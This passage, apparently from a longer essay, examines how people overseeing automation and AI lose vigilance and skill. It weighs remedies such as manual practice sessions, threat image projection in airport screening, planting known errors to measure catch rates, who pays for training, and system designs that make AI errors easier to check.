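A flight-simulator experiment offers direct evidence that a short period of manual work can help people catch more automation failures. In *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) had people watch for failures in an automated engine monitor while they also tracked a target and managed fuel, over three 30-minute sessions. Everyone caught few of the failures in the first 40 minutes. One group then did the engine task by hand for ten minutes, and caught significantly more failures after handing it back to the automation. A second group also improved, although only its members who had monitored poorly did the manual work. An employer might therefore save money by scheduling manual work only for the people who need it.

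Ten minutes is too short to relearn lost professional skills, so the break probably restored attention or reminded people what a failure looks like. It is a way to reduce deference, and the experiment followed its effect for only about 40 minutes.

To counter a slower loss of skill, the US Federal Aviation Administration issued a safety alert in January 2013 encouraging airlines to promote hand-flying when conditions allow. The advice fits the simulator studies in which recent practice predicted how well pilots flew by hand better than total experience did. But those studies compared pilots with different amounts of practice and did not assign extra practice to anyone. Hand-flying also does little for the skill Casner's pilots most lacked, keeping track of where they were and what came next. Pilots could practise that by navigating without the flight computer.

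Proposals for clinics, which Singh and colleagues attribute to Keren and colleagues (2026), include AI-free settings and a minimum number of cases that a doctor must handle alone before getting access to AI. The AI-free settings are for experts who might lose a skill, and the minimum caseload is for trainees who might never gain one. Tsim and colleagues propose reserving some training tasks for a human teacher and no AI, either because the tasks need judgement that AI cannot supply or because trainees would learn too little if AI did them. Their framework makes testable predictions, but they have not yet tested it. The Kamaishi schools applied much the same idea to children growing up with official warnings, giving them ten hours of disaster lessons a year.

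Two hospital studies come close to testing AI-free sessions, though neither was designed to. Polish endoscopists still did almost half of their colonoscopies without AI, yet their unaided detection fell. Japanese endoscopists also worked both with and without AI, and their unaided detection did not fall. Regular unaided work was therefore not enough to prevent a decline in Poland, and the Japanese doctors may not have needed it. If the Polish doctors had got into the habit of waiting for the AI's marks, they may have needed feedback on what they missed rather than more AI-free sessions.

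Practice without AI also puts real patients at risk. In the earlier worked example, having a doctor read a scan alone for practice was worthwhile only if it kept up her skill for more than 18 routine scans. A hospital that made one session in ten AI-free would have only nine routine scans for each practice scan, so on those numbers it would cause more errors than it prevented. The hospital could avoid most of the harm by running the AI on the practice scans afterwards and asking the doctor to recheck any where its reading differed from hers. This amounts to asking for her judgement first, and it also gives her feedback.

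### False threats in real luggage

People are more likely to miss rare things than common ones. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which people missed about 10 per cent of targets when targets were common and 30 to 40 per cent when they were rare. Airport screeners, who almost never see a bomb, face this problem, and so do people overseeing a very accurate AI, who rarely see it make an error.

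Many airports respond with threat image projection, which adds stored X-ray pictures of guns, knives and bombs to the images of 1 to 4 per cent of passengers' bags. When a screener reports a threat, the machine immediately shows whether it was fictional. If it was, she examines the bag again without the added picture.

Laboratory experiments support the idea. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, asked students to search for rare letters among similar ones. In one experiment, adding extra displays that always contained a target raised the share of ordinary targets found from 68.0 to 75.6 per cent, with no significant rise in false alarms. Eye-tracking showed that the students looked earlier at items resembling the targets that the researchers had inserted most often, but did not look at more items. In another experiment, a target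 type that the researchers never inserted was no easier to find than before.

Hopkin reports in *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* that professional screeners at US airports also did better during a block with many banned objects, and that the improvement carried over when such objects became rare again. Chen and Howe (2016) write in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* that the benefit can fade within a few dozen searches, so they tried inserting targets continuously.

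Chen and Howe compared a single reader, whose workload included many inserted targets, with the Australian practice of having two radiologists read each mammogram. Each reader looked at the same number of images under both systems. Volunteers searched for letters and then for blurry discs resembling tumours. With the inserted targets, they found more targets but also raised more false alarms. They became readier to say "yes" but did not clearly get better at telling tumours from harmless spots. In the letter search, they also took longer to declare an image clear, averaging 22.8 seconds with the inserted targets and 13.5 without. Chen and Howe advised against a clinical trial. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes a similar trade-off in an earlier set of seven experiments, where only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped people find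 rare ones, and false alarms rose.

Inserted threats are more clearly useful for measuring screeners' skill. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million of them, shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They compared the screeners' scores with their results in covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners found 79 per cent of these items on average. A screener who scored one standard deviation above average on the inserted images would be expected to find about 85 per cent.

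The study had no comparison airport without inserted threats, so it cannot show that inserting them improves detection of real ones. Scores on the inserted images rose over the four years, but screeners may just have come to recognize the images. As scores approached the maximum, the airport also had more trouble telling good screeners from weak ones. To rank screeners reliably enough for decisions about individuals, it needed 159 images per screener in the first six months and 324 in the last six, when 82 per cent of screeners had seen fewer than that. Some images also look fake because the bomb lies at an odd angle to everything else in the tray. *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025) found such flaws in about one image in six, but estimated that removing them would raise the miss rate only from 11.7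 to 12.8 per cent.

An employer could plant known errors in an AI's output in the same way, to measure directly what share of them a person catches. Ordinary work records cannot provide this catch rate. About 100 planted errors would be enough to estimate one person's rate to within roughly 10 percentage points. If errors were planted at the airport's rate of 2.9 per cent, a doctor who checks 50 cases a day would see that many in about 70 working days. Whenever she missed one, the employer could show her the same case later without the AI. If she then got it right, she had probably deferred to the AI the first time, and if she got it wrong, she probably needed teaching.

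The employer would have to withdraw every planted error before anyone acted on it. Becker's results also suggest that overseers would get better only at finding errors like the planted ones, and an AI's most dangerous mistakes may be ones nobody thought to plant. Still, the European Union requires extra training for baggage screeners who score too low on inserted threats, while its AI Act sets no such test for people who oversee AI.

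### Who pays for the practice

Most of these remedies slow work down now to reduce errors later, but the employer may not be the one who benefits. Singh and colleagues cite the economist Gary Becker's 1962 argument that a competitive firm will not pay for training its workers can use anywhere, because a trained worker can demand her full value from another employer. Workers pay for the training instead, by accepting lower wages while they learn. A hospital that gives doctors AI-free sessions has slower clinics, and a rival may hire the doctors afterwards.

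Employers sometimes pay for general training. Singh and colleagues also cite work by Acemoglu and Pischke showing that firms can profit from it when wages rise more slowly than skill. In their own model of the human fallback, firms may also use skill-building jobs to attract workers. About half of the business leaders in a 2026 survey by Boston Consulting Group said they had already seen deskilling, so ignorance is probably not the main obstacle. If a regulator required unaided practice from every employer, none would be at a disadvantage for being the only one to provide it. But employers would also have to pay for practice in workplaces where it does no good, and no trial has yet shown which those are.

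### Changing the system instead

Training has to reach every overseer and be repeated as people forget or leave, whereas a change to a central system reaches all its users at once. This is one of the few ways centralization makes oversight easier.

The most promising changes make errors easier to check. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. A legal AI that links each claim to the relevant contract clause meets that condition better than one that adds three paragraphs of argument. Hiding part of the answer is less reliable. In another study that *AI Watchdog* cites, partial solutions reduced reliance on wrong answers, but complete solutions reduced it more. The best design may depend on whether the user is checking or learning, since a tutor that held back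 answers protected the Turkish students from harm. *Is AI making us dumber?* (Rosen, 2026) similarly reports that tools that guide people instead of answering may help them keep their skills.

Designers can also reduce how much judgement the overseer needs. The disaster response switch does this for residents, who only have to recognize one agreed sign. The traffic light in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* does something similar for physicians. Singh and colleagues also describe a model by Dai and Singh in which doctors tend to rely too much on the first opinion they hear. Under this model, AI should screen low-risk patients and give a second opinion on high-risk ones, so that doctors form their own view first where a mistake would matter most.

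These changes are often better to try before training, because they can help within days and don't require anyone to be willing to practise. They do less for people who have to work when the system is down. An independent check also shifts the need for skill to the checker. If hospitals keep senior doctors as tie-breakers but let AI do the junior doctors' work, the junior doctors may not develop the skill to take over as tie-breakers when the senior doctors retire.
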